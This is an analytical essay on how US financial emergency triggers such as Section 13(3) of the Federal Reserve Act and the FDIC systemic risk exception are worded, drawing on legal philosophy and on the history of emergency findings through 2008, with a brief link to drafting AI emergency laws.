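# Open-textured legal triggers for declaring financial emergencies, and what they teach about wording an AI emergency finding

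## What an emergency trigger is, and how three American financial laws word theirs

An emergency trigger is a legal condition that must hold before officials may use an emergency power, such as lending to unusual borrowers or taking over a failing company. Someone must make a formal determination, usually in writing, that the condition holds. This determination is called the finding. Legislatures word most financial triggers in general terms and a few as numbers. Drafters outside finance now face the same choice. The FRONTIER Act, an American AI bill of 2026, would allow emergency orders on a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", a phrase about as general as those in the banking statutes.

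Officials often make these findings over a weekend. Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday, March 10, 2023. By Sunday evening the authorities had announced that its depositors would get all their money back, including sums above the $250,000 that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures. That promise and a similar one at Signature Bank cost the FDIC an estimated $16.7 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). The FDIC could lawfully make such a promise only if the alternative "would have serious adverse effects on economic conditions or financial stability", a test that goes back to a 1991 act. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, meanwhile opened a new lending program under a condition that Congress wrote in 1932.

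### Open texture

In 1945, the philosopher of language Friedrich Waismann named the difficulty of fitting old words to new events "open texture". *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a predicate P as having open texture if there could be an object *a* for which neither the established use of P nor the facts settle whether P applies to *a*. In Waismann's example, if the cat next door grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, the established use of the word "cat" would not settle whether the animal should still be called one.

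Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" and "pink" are vague because speakers use them in varying ways, and a more exact rule can fix that. For example, Shapiro and Roberts suggest agreeing to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. Open texture remains even after the rule is made more exact, because nobody knows beforehand where doubt will arise. If a drafter requires share prices to fall by 20 percent, the rule still doesn't cover a day when the exchange never opens.

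Philosophers disagree about how far open texture reaches. On a common view, words for natural kinds such as gold escape it, since science will in time fix their boundaries. "Financial stability" is not a natural kind, so this exception does not cover it. Shapiro and Roberts also observe that open texture can appear when something speakers took for granted stops being true. The word "mother" caused little trouble while the woman who produced the egg was always the woman who carried the child. The 1932 lending law contains a similar assumption. Before lending, a Federal Reserve bank must have evidence that the borrower cannot get adequate credit "from other banking institutions". This test made sense when a business short of cash went to a bank. Someone must interpret it before applying it to a securities dealer that raises its money in markets.

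The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the standard legal example in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a car, but whether it covers a bicycle or a pair of roller skates is open to argument. Hart called the plain cases the core of the rule and the arguable ones its penumbra. He adopted Waismann's term "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961).

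Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied that even the core depends on what the rule is for. He imagined local patriots wanting to mount a working truck from the Second World War in the park as a memorial. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer 2008) explains that the truck is a vehicle in ordinary talk, but that Fuller thought nobody could know whether the ban covered it without consulting the ban's purpose. A similar question arose in the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, when officials relied on the FDIC's exception, which Congress had meant for dealing with failing banks, to justify two programs open to all banks, including healthy ones. In 2010 Congress ruled out that reading by limiting the exception to banks already in receivership, meaning banks that the FDIC has taken over to wind them up.

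According to the Pomona College course notes *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), Hart answered sceptics who concluded that legal language settles nothing by arguing that a law can be unclear in some applications without being unclear in general, and that most laws apply plainly enough for people to follow them. This answer is weaker for emergency triggers than for a rule banning vehicles from a park. Cars arrive at parks every day, whereas emergency powers exist for events out of the ordinary, so a larger share of the cases will be new. If a trigger contains the word "unusual", its own terms apply it to cases where past usage gives the least guidance.

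### Rules and standards

Lawyers separate rules from standards by how much the law settles in advance. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, specifies the facts that decide a case. A standard specifies only the quality that matters, such as "reasonable care" in driving, and someone must judge afterwards which facts show that a driver took or failed to take it. The difference is one of degree. "No vehicles in the park" is a rule, but what counts as a vehicle is sometimes unclear, and a standard becomes more like a rule as decisions under it accumulate.

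Emergency triggers range from rules to standards. The purest rule is a quantitative threshold, which a measured quantity either passes or does not. An open-textured standard is worded generally, so applying it to new cases requires judgment. A mixed trigger combines the two, for instance by making a number create a presumption that officials can rebut. Which type requires the fewest resources depends largely on how often similar cases recur and how alike they are. All three have some open texture, because even a threshold that avoids doubt about the word "serious" leaves doubt about how to define the quantity being measured.

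### The parts of a trigger

A drafter can set several parts of an emergency law separately. The law describes the circumstances that must exist, and it may also require a finding that using the power would help, though some laws leave this out. It has to name who decides, what vote they need, and what record they must make. It also defines the power granted and when that power ends. Strictly, only the required facts and votes are conditions of acting, but the parts affect one another. A loose description of the emergency is less dangerous if the power is narrow, or if several independent people must agree that the description fits.

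Three American laws show how differently Congress has set them. All three are in the U.S. Code's *Banks and Banking* title, title 12.

Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets the Federal Reserve lend beyond the banks that usually borrow from it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* calls this an "obscure provision". The Federal Reserve had not used it for nonbank financial firms since the 1930s, but revived it in response to the crisis of 2007 to 2009.

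When a bank fails, the FDIC must normally handle the failure in the way that costs its insurance fund least, and it may not increase the fund's losses by protecting uninsured depositors or other creditors. The systemic risk exception lifts both restrictions.

The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 reform of financial regulation, created the orderly liquidation authority. It lets the government put a failing financial company into FDIC receivership when bankruptcy, or the other procedure that would normally apply, looks too dangerous. Its trigger is in the U.S. Code section titled *Systemic risk determination*.

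| Part | Section 13(3), 12 U.S.C. 343(3) | Systemic risk exception, 12 U.S.C. 1823(c)(4)(G) | Orderly liquidation authority, 12 U.S.C. 5383 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the world | "unusual and exigent circumstances" | For a bank in receivership, keeping to the two restrictions "would have serious adverse effects on economic conditions or financial stability" | The company is in default or in danger of it; its failure and ordinary resolution "would have serious adverse effects on financial stability in the United States"; no viable private alternative exists |
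| Claim that action would help | None | Action "would avoid or mitigate such adverse effects" | Action would avoid or mitigate the effects, taking into account its effectiveness, its cost to the Treasury and any added risk-taking |
| Who decides | Federal Reserve Board, ordinarily by at least five votes; the Treasury Secretary must approve the program first | Treasury Secretary, consulting the President, on the written recommendation of two-thirds of the FDIC board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board | The same officials, with two-thirds of the members "then serving"; other bodies replace the FDIC for brokers and insurers |
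| Record | Report to Congress within 7 days, including the justification; updates every 30 days | Documentation; notice to Congress within 3 days, with the basis; later audits | Eight-part recommendation; documentation; notice to Congress within 24 hours of the receiver's appointment; later reports and an audit |
| Power released | Secured lending through programs with broad-based eligibility | Other action or assistance to wind up the bank | FDIC receivership of the company |
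| End | No fixed date; the Board sets the period, and its regulations must ensure timely termination | No fixed date; the power covers only winding up the bank | No date in section 5383; the power covers only liquidation |

The Federal Reserve Board has seven seats, and another section of the Federal Reserve Act relaxes the five-vote requirement when too few governors are in office or available. For a broker or dealer, the Securities and Exchange Commission takes the FDIC's place in the liquidation vote. For an insurance company, the Director of the Federal Insurance Office, a Treasury unit, must approve. The words "then serving" matter when seats are empty. If two of the Board's seven seats are empty, two-thirds of the serving members is four votes, while two-thirds of a full board is five. The systemic risk exception refers only to two-thirds of "the members", which leaves room for argument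 about which count applies.

### A condition of the market, or a comparison of two futures

The trigger in Section 13(3) is the existence of "unusual and exigent circumstances". "Unusual" compares the present with the past, and "exigent" means that the situation demands prompt action. Both are required, so a slow decline in lending over several years might not qualify because it isn't exigent, nor might a routine squeeze at the end of a quarter, because it isn't unusual. The phrase doesn't refer to a particular firm. The Board doesn't have to find that its loans will work, although its regulations must ensure that programs supply liquidity to the financial system and do not rescue a failing company. Separately, each borrower must lack adequate credit elsewhere and must not be insolvent.

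Under the systemic risk exception, the Treasury Secretary must find that serious harm would follow if the FDIC kept to the least costly method for a named bank and uninsured depositors bore their losses. The Secretary must also find that departing from that method would avoid or mitigate the harm. "Mitigate" sets a low bar, since even a small reduction in the harm would satisfy it.

This structure makes a finding hard to check even in hindsight, because once the FDIC has acted, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had not. The Congressional Research Service's account of 2023 leaves open whether the guarantee prevented a wider run on deposits or whether other banks could have met the withdrawals on their own. Section 13(3) calls for evidence about present market conditions, which can at least be inspected later, though people will still differ over whether those conditions amounted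 to an emergency.

The orderly liquidation authority requires the same kind of comparison, with ordinary bankruptcy or another resolution procedure as the baseline, along with more findings. Besides those in the table, the Secretary must find that the effect on creditors, shareholders and others is appropriate given the benefit to financial stability. Two other required findings are close to yes-or-no questions: that the company fits the statutory definition of a financial company, and that a federal regulator has ordered it to convert any convertible debt subject to such an order.

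The two firm-level laws also differ on when to consider how intervention affects incentives. Under Dodd-Frank, the Secretary must weigh "the potential to increase excessive risk taking" before liquidating a company. Under the systemic risk exception, auditors review the effect on banks' and depositors' incentives afterward, so the Secretary can make a valid finding without mentioning it. The exception is also broader, since harm to "economic conditions" is enough even if the financial system itself would remain stable.

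### Where the safeguards lie

None of the three laws defines its key phrase. Congress amended Section 13(3) in 1935, 1991 and 2010, according to the history in the U.S. Code, and each time it changed the terms of the lending but kept the phrase "unusual and exigent circumstances." The 2010 amendment replaced loans to "any individual, partnership, or corporation" with loans through programs of broad-based eligibility, and it ruled out programs built to save a single company. The same act restricted the systemic risk exception to banks in receivership, again without changing the description of the emergency.

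The orderly liquidation authority does define "default or in danger of default". A company qualifies if it is in bankruptcy or likely to enter it promptly, if it is likely to lose substantially all its capital with no reasonable prospect of avoiding that, if its assets are likely to be less than its obligations, or if it is likely to be unable to pay its debts in the normal course. Each test includes a forecast but directs an official to particular facts. "Serious adverse effects" has no such list. Under a U.S. Code provision on court approval, a judge reviews the findings that rest on the defined terms, which are that the company is a financial company and that it is in default or in danger of default.

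Congress also required several officials to agree and to put their reasons in writing. The Treasury Secretary must agree to any program under Section 13(3) and any finding under the other two laws. The Secretary must consult the President but does not need his consent. These requirements protect better against one official acting alone than against a shared mistake, because in a crisis the officials are likely to be looking at the same figures and fearing the same headlines. The Congressional Research Service warns that broad discretion can give policymakers "itchy trigger fingers". Skinner (2025), in *Financial Stability and Bank Agency Discretion*, objects that the 2023 guarantee went ahead even though Congress intended caps on deposit insurance to limit such sweeping commitments.

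The argument for broad wording is that systemic risk is unpredictable and moves fast, so a narrower trigger might not cover the next crisis. Tighter procedures seem less likely to cause that problem. The Congressional Research Service points out that the limits Congress put on Section 13(3) in 2010 did not stop the Federal Reserve from acting aggressively in the COVID-19 pandemic or from creating a new program in 2023. Two episodes cannot show that the limits never delayed or deterred anything, but they are some evidence that such limits would not disable the power.

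In 2026 Congress again changed the procedure, through a housing law, and left the clause that contains the trigger unchanged. Section 905 of GovInfo's *Public Law 119-101* (2026), approved on July 11, sets reporting requirements that follow a finding under the systemic risk exception. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) requires the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report within 60 days of a finding and again 180 days later. Its reports must now cover mismanagement and pay at the failed bank as well as failures of supervision. The bank's regulator must report within 90 days, include its examination reports from the previous three years, and report again 210 days later.

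## Choosing between a standard and a number

Congress could have replaced "unusual and exigent circumstances" with a number each time it amended Section 13(3). There is an economic argument for keeping the words, although it concerns law in general and fits emergencies imperfectly.

### Paying before or paying after

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a judge or official decides what a standard requires afterwards. To set a speed limit, lawmakers have to study roads and accidents and choose a figure. If they forbid only "excessive" speed, they can skip that study, but a court must decide how fast was too fast for each driver who contests a charge.

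A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because lawmakers must investigate situations that may never arise. Once the law is in force, though, a rule is easier to use. People can learn what it requires by reading it, whereas under a standard they must predict what a judge will think, and many won't pay for legal advice. A rule also leaves judges only the facts to find, while a standard requires them to decide what the law requires given those facts.

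Lawmakers pay the extra cost of writing a rule once, but the rule saves money each time it applies. A rule that costs D more to write and saves s per use breaks even after D/s uses, so one that costs an extra $1 million and saves $10,000 per use breaks even at the hundredth use. The savings build up only if the cases are alike, because lawmakers must write a new provision for each new problem.

Kaplow also separated when a decision is made from how detailed it is. Lawmakers can write a detailed rule, and a trigger made of twenty measured conditions would still be a rule. A judge can also apply a standard crudely, so that it catches harmless cases and lets harmful ones through, which is a familiar complaint about rules. A drafter should therefore compare a number with the judgment officials are likely to reach on a Sunday afternoon rather than with ideal judgment.

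### Rare and varied events

Emergencies are rare and differ from one another, so on this reasoning standards suit them better than rules. If Congress had put figures in the 1932 lending law, officials in 2008 would have had to apply them to firms and markets the drafters had never seen. Later emergencies were different again, with a pandemic in 2020 and the failure in 2023 of a bank whose depositors held far more than the insured amount. Writing rules for all of these would have taken a separate provision for each, and probably many more for crises that never came.

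The argument is weaker when a single decision can cost billions. If better wording had cut the estimated $16.7 billion cost of the March 2023 guarantees by just 1 percent, it would have saved $167 million, far more than drafting could plausibly cost. So preparation can be worth paying for even if the wording is expected to be used only once. But spending more does not reveal what the next crisis will look like, so some of the effort may be better spent collecting data or listing the factors officials must consider than choosing a number.

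Haste weakens the argument too. A court deciding whether a driver took reasonable care has months to hear evidence, but officials making an emergency finding may have only a weekend and incomplete figures. They still know things that no drafter could have known, such as which bank has failed and who its depositors are, but they have little time to work out what "serious" ought to mean. A court cannot easily do it for them either. The essay *Clarity Before Crisis* argues that courts cannot reliably assess crisis conditions during a crisis.

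A standard also leaves room for the decider's own interests, because an official who wants an emergency power usually makes the first ruling on whether the standard is met, whereas a driver doesn't rule on whether his own speed was excessive. The public will blame the official if a bank collapses, but the cost of an unnecessary rescue is spread over many people, and nobody can prove that the bank's failure would have been harmless. This gives officials a reason to find an emergency, though fear of hostile hearings in Congress can push them the other way. A number leaves less room for these motives, provided that the official doesn't control the data.

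### An invented example

The following figures are invented. Suppose officials will face 100 events that might be emergencies, and 10 of them really are. A miss is a real emergency that the trigger fails to catch, and a false alarm is an event it catches that isn't an emergency. A share q of the real emergencies is novel, meaning unlike anything the drafters had in mind.

A numerical trigger misses 5 percent of familiar emergencies and 40 percent of novel ones, and it raises false alarms in 5 percent of the 90 non-emergencies. Officials applying a standard miss 10 percent of emergencies, whether familiar or novel, but raise false alarms in 15 percent of the non-emergencies.

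The number therefore produces 0.5 + 3.5q misses and 4.5 false alarms, and the standard produces 1 miss and 13.5 false alarms. If a miss costs 50 and a false alarm costs 10, then:

- the number costs 50(0.5 + 3.5q) + 10(4.5) = 70 + 175q
- the standard costs 50(1) + 10(13.5) = 185

The standard produces a smaller loss once q exceeds about 66 percent. If a miss instead counts as a loss of 200, the total loss is 145 + 700q under the number and 335 under the standard, and the break-even value of q falls to about 27 percent.

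| Share of emergencies that are novel | Number, miss costs 50 | Standard, miss costs 50 | Number, miss costs 200 | Standard, miss costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 185 | 145 | 335 |
| 25% | 114 | 185 | 320 | 335 |
| 50% | 158 | 185 | 495 | 335 |
| 75% | 201 | 185 | 670 | 335 |
| 100% | 245 | 185 | 845 | 335 |

The case for a standard grows stronger as misses become more harmful, but only up to a point. If fewer than one emergency in seven is novel, the number produces fewer misses as well as fewer false alarms, so it is the better choice however bad a miss would be. Catastrophic stakes therefore justify a standard only if the drafter also expects a fair share of emergencies to be novel. If a miss is less than three times as bad as a false alarm, the number is the better choice even when every emergency is novel.

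The example leaves out delay. Officials may lose days arguing over whether a standard is met, or over how to measure the quantity behind a number, and a correct finding that comes too late has much the same effect as a miss. The example also assumes that errors are honest, but an official might knowingly declare a false emergency to get the power. Finally, it assumes that the trigger does not affect events. People who know a threshold can act before it is reached, as investors did when they withdrew cash from money market funds nearing a published liquidity limit. A vague trigger can change behaviour too, since banks and their creditors may take more risk if they expect officials to interpret it generously.

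Deliberate misuse could reverse the result. If a miss counts as a loss of 50, and officials using the standard raised false alarms in more than about 22 percent of non-emergencies instead of 15 percent, the number would produce a smaller loss than the standard at every value of q. The case for a standard depends heavily on what keeps officials from using it too freely, and legal scholars disagree about that.

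### Politics as the restraint

In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), the law professors Posner and Vermeule argue that law does little to restrain government in a crisis and that most of the restraint comes from politics. They compare the American government's responses to the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008, and draw on Carl Schmitt, a German jurist of the Weimar period who thought that legislatures and courts "come too late" to a crisis.

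They argue that Congress faces a dilemma. Before a crisis, legislators cannot foresee events, so they either write nothing or write standards too vague for courts to enforce. Even if they could foresee everything, few would have a reason to push for an emergency law, because uncertainty about who will gain and lose from it reduces support as well as opposition. Once the crisis has begun, Congress is too large and slow to manage it, so legislators give the executive most of what it asks for.

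Officials meanwhile rely on old laws. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt regulated the banks under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which Congress had passed for other purposes. In 2008 the Federal Reserve used the 1932 lending law to rescue the insurer AIG. Posner and Vermeule consider this a purchase in the form of a loan, because a trust for the Treasury's benefit was to receive 79.9 percent of AIG's stock. Careful wording achieves little if officials will stretch whatever text they have.

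Yet wording seems to have had some effect in the same episode. Posner and Vermeule themselves think that doubts about the legality of the AIG rescue may have helped prompt the Treasury to ask Congress for clearer authority. Congress then bargained over the Treasury's draft, which asked for some $700 billion and ruled out any court review. The House voted down one version of the bill. The law that passed gave the Treasury even wider powers in some respects, but it added oversight, released the money in stages and allowed some court review.

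This bargaining is their best evidence that politics restrains the executive, and it took place because the Treasury needed a new law. An official acting under a trigger already in force doesn't need a vote. In March 2023 the authorities announced the deposit guarantees without asking Congress for anything. Such an official is restrained only by concern for reputation, which is an unreliable guide to whether an emergency is real. Posner and Vermeule attribute the Bush administration's greater boldness after 2001 largely to its greater popularity and credibility at the time. By that logic, popular officials face the least restraint, whether or not their findings are sound.

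Posner and Vermeule also said that their view would have been proved wrong for security if Congress had responded to the September 11 attacks with a law restricting the president in future security emergencies. A year after they wrote, Congress did something close to this for finance when it limited Section 13(3) and the systemic risk exception in 2010. They partly answer this by allowing that Congress sometimes passes such laws when the public is angry and then fails to enforce them. The 2010 limits have lasted longer than that answer suggests, but Congress left the descriptions of the emergency as vague as before. This is evidence against the claim that legislatures cannot restrict emergency powers in advance, and some evidence for the narrower claim that they will not define the emergency.

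Posner and Vermeule argue that judges defer to the executive whatever the official standard of review, because they rule long after the event, when undoing a rescue would recreate the danger. *Judicial Review of Emergency Administration* (2022) reports a different trend, in which judges are willing to apply the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies, during emergencies. The paper stresses the harm that presidential control does to vulnerable groups. People harmed in this way have strong reasons to sue, but a bank rescue mainly hands out benefits, so the trend may not extend to financial findings.

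They make their normative claims more cautiously than their descriptive ones. Their earlier book, *Terror in the Balance* (2007), argued that the executive deserves deference in weighing security against liberty. In the 2009 article they rely mostly on the principle that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible, and they decline to say that Congress delegates either too much or too little. Even if Congress cannot manage a crisis, it might still be able to require that emergency powers lapse.

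### Votes and deadlines

In *The Emergency Constitution*, Bruce Ackerman (2004) proposed a requirement of this kind for terrorist attacks. He feared that each attack would bring new repressive laws that never ended. Under his scheme, the executive could act alone for one week if the legislature was in session and two weeks if it was not. The emergency would then end unless a majority voted to continue it for two or three months. Extending it for another two months would take 60 percent of the vote, the following two months 70 percent, and any later period 80 percent, so after roughly seven months a little over a fifth of the legislators could block an extension.

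Under such a scheme a loosely worded trigger is tolerable, because an official who misuses it can act alone for only a week or two. Congress also doesn't have to act to stop the executive, since the power ends if legislators do nothing. In the invented example, suppose that early expiry halves the harm from a false alarm from 10 to 5, while the harm from a miss stays at 50. The standard then becomes the less harmful choice once 40 percent of emergencies are novel, instead of 66 percent. Short terms and general wording therefore work well together, as long as the power doesn't lapse during a real emergency.

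Ackerman worried that officials might use the emergency powers he proposed for middling troubles. He drew on the ancient Roman dictatorship for a way to check this. Rome's two chief executives, the consuls, could appoint a dictator with vast powers for at most six months, but the consul making the appointment could not choose himself, so he had to give up power to declare an emergency. Ackerman counts about ninety dictators in three hundred years and none who overstayed. He thought the arrangement impractical today, but a law can still separate the person who makes a finding from the person who gains power by it. The systemic risk exception does this in part, since the Treasury Secretary makes the finding and the FDIC uses the power. Under Section 13(3), the Federal Reserve Board does both, and the Treasury Secretary's approval is the main outside check.

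Some financial measures fit Ackerman's timetable badly. The Federal Reserve can close a lending program to new borrowers when a vote fails, but the FDIC could not have withdrawn its promise to Silicon Valley Bank's depositors a week later without inviting the panic it was trying to stop. A guarantee that might lapse in two weeks would also do less to calm depositors. This is a serious difficulty, because Ackerman says the purpose of emergency powers is to calm the public. When an act can't be undone, the check has to come beforehand, such as a requirement that several bodies agree.

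Ackerman's case for building a machinery of votes and deadlines also depends on emergencies recurring. He accepted that if a society were lucky enough to meet a serious crisis only once or twice in a lifetime, judges might cope by being lenient during the crisis and strict afterwards. *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (Tribe and Gudridge, 2004), a reply to Ackerman, identifies frequent recurrence as an assumption he asks readers to accept. In finance the assumption looks reasonable, because American officials used emergency powers in 2008, 2020 and 2023. It resembles Kaplow's point about frequency, except that votes and deadlines are worth designing if emergencies recur in any form, while a number is worth choosing only if they recur in similar form.

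### Legality

David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher, rejected the idea that law must give way in an emergency. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006) he distinguished legal "black holes", where the law does not constrain officials at all, from "grey holes", where the constraints are too weak to stop officials doing as they please. He thought grey holes were worse because they make unchecked power look lawful. He also warned, in a passage Posner and Vermeule quote, that judges who pay only lip service to the rule of law in exceptional cases will come to treat ordinary cases differently.

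A vague trigger with procedural requirements could be a grey hole. Officials would consult each other, document their reasons and notify Congress, but nobody with the power to object would test whether the reasons are good. A general standard can meet Dyzenhaus's objection without a number, as long as officials must justify what they do to someone who can reject the justification.

In practice, it is hard to find someone who can test the reasons in time. *Clarity Before Crisis* would address this by having Congress define factual triggers, limit the tools agencies can use and require openness from the moment they act. This would make a finding easier to check, but facts chosen in advance, like a number, can miss a new kind of crisis. The limits on tools and the duty of openness avoid that problem because they don't depend on predicting what the crisis will look like.

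Drafters who keep a general standard can apply a modest version of Dyzenhaus's test by asking the agency, before any crisis, to describe a large bank failure that would not have "serious adverse effects". If the agency cannot describe one, the standard excludes nothing, and a reviewer will have no basis for rejecting a finding.

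## Making a finding of "unusual and exigent circumstances"

More than ninety years of loans and refusals under Section 13(3) give some idea of what "unusual and exigent circumstances" excludes in practice. Congress took less than a week to adopt the phrase in July 1932, adapting it from a law it had passed that February.

### Where the phrase came from

Before 1932 the twelve regional Reserve Banks lent only to banks that had joined the Federal Reserve System. They lent mainly against "real bills", short-term debts that businesses had run up to make or sell goods. *The Political Origins of Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act* (Sastry 2018) describes how the Depression broke down both limits. The Glass-Steagall Act of February 1932 (not the later, more famous one that separated commercial from investment banking) let the Reserve Banks lend to small member banks on any satisfactory collateral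 "in exceptional and exigent circumstances". Five members of the Federal Reserve Board had to approve, borrowers paid a penalty rate, and the power expired on March 3, 1933. Senator Carter Glass insisted on a fixed expiry date because he expected the old rules to return.

That July, Congress passed a bill allowing the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government lender, to make loans "to any person". Charles Hamlin, a member of the Federal Reserve Board, thought the central bank should have that power, and telephoned Glass on Saturday, July 9. President Hoover vetoed the bill on Monday. Glass introduced what became Section 13(3) the same day, and the Senate passed a version on Tuesday. Hamlin's colleagues complained that Congress was changing the Federal Reserve Act without giving them time to consider it. Hoover signed Section 13(3) into law on July 21.

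Glass's version kept "exigent" and the five-vote requirement, dropped the penalty rate, and used "unusual" instead of "exceptional". Hamlin had sent him a draft, but it has not survived, so nobody knows which of them chose the word. The Senate limited the power to two years. Glass removed that limit when the two chambers reconciled their bills, so wording adapted from an earlier one-year law became the trigger for a permanent power.

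William Poole, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, had a lawyer look for an explanation of the phrase "unusual and exigent circumstances." In a memorandum that Poole attached to *Testimony of William Poole* (2012), the lawyer reported that Congress never discussed its meaning in committee or in debate.

### Small loans and a long disuse

The Board made its first finding five days after Hoover signed the law. The Reserve Banks had been asking businesses about credit, and on July 22 the head of the Board sent Hoover early results. Hoover was shocked at how many borrowers reported refusals and wrote back that an emergency of the kind named in the law "has now arisen". On July 26 the Board authorised lending for six months.

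The Board's members spent their effort on words other than "unusual and exigent circumstances". They debated whether "discount" allowed them to make ordinary secured loans or only to buy real bills, and at first adopted the narrower reading. They also decided that "corporation" did not include a bank.

They renewed the authority every six months until July 1936. In those four years the Reserve Banks made 123 loans totalling about $1.5 million, an average of roughly $12,000. A typewriter manufacturer received the largest, $300,000, and a vegetable grower received $250,000. Wheelock, in *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers*, attributes the low total to an interest rate higher than the one member banks paid and to better terms under later laws.

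One of those laws, passed in 1934, let the Reserve Banks lend working capital to established businesses for up to five years in "exceptional circumstances". By the end of 1935 they had approved 1,993 loans worth about $124.5 million, according to *The History of a Powerful Paragraph* (Fettig, 2008). As a rough comparison, that sum is some eighty times the Section 13(3) total in the same depression. The 1934 trigger was worded much like the 1932 one, so the terms of the loans explain the gap far better than the description of the emergency does.

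The panic of early 1933 is a similar case. By March every state had closed its banks or restricted withdrawals, so the circumstances were clearly unusual and exigent. Yet when President Roosevelt's secretary asked the Board to let banks outside the System borrow under Section 13(3), the Board refused to change its reading of "corporation". Congress had to pass a separate law on March 24 to give those banks access for a year.

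The Board reversed that reading in 1966, when savings banks and similar lenders were struggling. It authorised loans that year and again in 1969, but made none. In 1970 the Nixon administration sought help for the Penn Central railroad. The request stalled in Congress, and the Federal Reserve instead promised to support banks that needed help with businesses caught up in the railroad's debts. Its officials advised against lending to New York City in 1975, and it made no loans to airlines after the September 11 attacks in 2001, though some observers suggested them. Fettig does not attribute any of these refusals to the phrase "unusual and exigent circumstances", and it would be hard to argue that the week after September 11 was neither unusual nor exigent.

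In 1991 Congress removed the restriction to real bills. Senator Chris Dodd proposed the change so that the Federal Reserve could lend to securities firms in an event like the stock market crash of 1987, and it made such loans in 2008.

### Bear Stearns

On March 11, 2008, the Board used Section 13(3) to set up a program that lent Treasury securities to primary dealers, the large securities firms that trade directly with the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Two days later Bear Stearns, an investment bank with about $399 billion in assets, ran short of cash. It had relied heavily for funding on repurchase agreements, which are short-term loans secured by securities.

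According to the Federal Reserve's *Report Pursuant to Section 129 of the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act*, Bear Stearns's managers warned on Thursday evening that many lenders would refuse to renew their loans the next morning and that the firm would probably have to file for bankruptcy. Geithner (2008), in *Actions by the New York Fed in Response to Liquidity Pressures*, recalls joining a conference call that night as president of the New York Reserve Bank. On Friday the Board found unusual and exigent circumstances because it feared that a sudden default would lead lenders to withdraw from the repurchase market and so endanger other large firms. The New York Reserve Bank lent $12.9 billion through JPMorgan Chase against $13.8 billion of Bear Stearns's assets, and got its money back on Monday with nearly $4 million in interest.

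The Board had more trouble with the vote than with the finding. It had five members in office, and one was flying back from Helsinki. The other four relied on the exception to the five-vote rule, which applies only if the available members are unanimous.

The public learned almost nothing of the reasons at the time. The Federal Reserve (2008) announced the vote in a two-sentence statement that did not mention an emergency. Poole's lawyer later wrote that the Board had "merely asserted" that unusual and exigent circumstances existed. That criticism is fair to the press statement but not to the minutes, in which the Board cited "the fragile condition of the financial markets", the firm's prominence and the contagion it expected (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 2008).

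On Sunday afternoon the Board approved a loan of up to $30 billion to help JPMorgan buy Bear Stearns, and a program for primary dealers. According to minutes released by the Federal Reserve (2008), the Board based the dealer program on "rapidly changing developments" in the markets where dealers raised money. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 110-974* later focused on the 96 hours around that weekend.

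### The findings of autumn 2008

The minutes collected in the Federal Reserve's *Discount Window Lending* (2008) cover most of the later findings. Several concern commercial paper (short-term corporate debt) or money market funds, which hold such debt and let investors withdraw cash quickly.

| Date | Facts the Board recorded | What it authorised |
|---|---|---|
| September 16 | The insurer AIG faced an extreme cash shortage and imminent bankruptcy; its failure would probably affect markets that were already fragile | Up to $85 billion for two years, with all of AIG's assets as security |
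| September 19 | Money market funds could not easily raise cash for withdrawals, and few buyers wanted commercial paper backed by loans | Loans to banks that bought such paper from the funds |
| September 21 | Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley needed support while they became bank holding companies | Loans to their securities subsidiaries and to Merrill Lynch's |
| October 7 | The amount of commercial paper had shrunk, its interest rates had risen, and companies had to refinance more of it daily | Loans to a vehicle that bought new paper directly from companies |
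| October 21 | Money market funds and other investors were increasingly unable to sell assets to meet withdrawals | Loans to private vehicles that bought short-term assets from them |
| November 23 | Investors were losing confidence in Citigroup, which threatened its funding | A backup loan against a pool of assets, which Citigroup never used |

In each case the Board introduced its authorisation with the words "Given the unusual and exigent circumstances". It took the emergency as given and did not explain why the evidence amounted to an emergency. The evidence also varies in quality. Anyone with market data can check the three statements about commercial paper on October 7, although the minutes give no figures. Apart from the firms' need for support, there is almost nothing to check in the entry for September 21.

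Most of the recorded discussion concerns how to lend: what collateral to take, how to price the loans and how to protect the Federal Reserve from losses. On October 3 the Board did ask one searching question: whether the commercial paper market lacked cash or investors had good reason to doubt the borrowers. The same day it approved direct loans to money market funds. A week later it withdrew that program, unused, after market participants objected to the design, although the emergency had not eased.

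Lending under the section peaked at about $710 billion in November. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Federal Reserve created six broad programs during the crisis, one of which it never used, and gave special assistance to AIG, Bear Stearns, Citigroup and Bank of America.

### The refusal to lend to Lehman Brothers

Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, filed for bankruptcy early on Monday, September 15, 2008, after getting no loan that would have kept it open. The day before, the Board had widened the collateral that primary dealers could use, to prepare for the possible unwinding of "a major financial institution", evidently Lehman. It cited unusual and exigent circumstances that had "continued since" March. On Tuesday it lent to AIG. If officials had refused Lehman because there was no emergency, they would have contradicted their own findings from just before and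 just after the bankruptcy.

They cited a lack of collateral. Section 13(3) required a loan to be "secured to the satisfaction of the Federal Reserve Bank", and Ben Bernanke, then the Federal Reserve's chairman, has maintained that Lehman did not have enough good assets to pledge.

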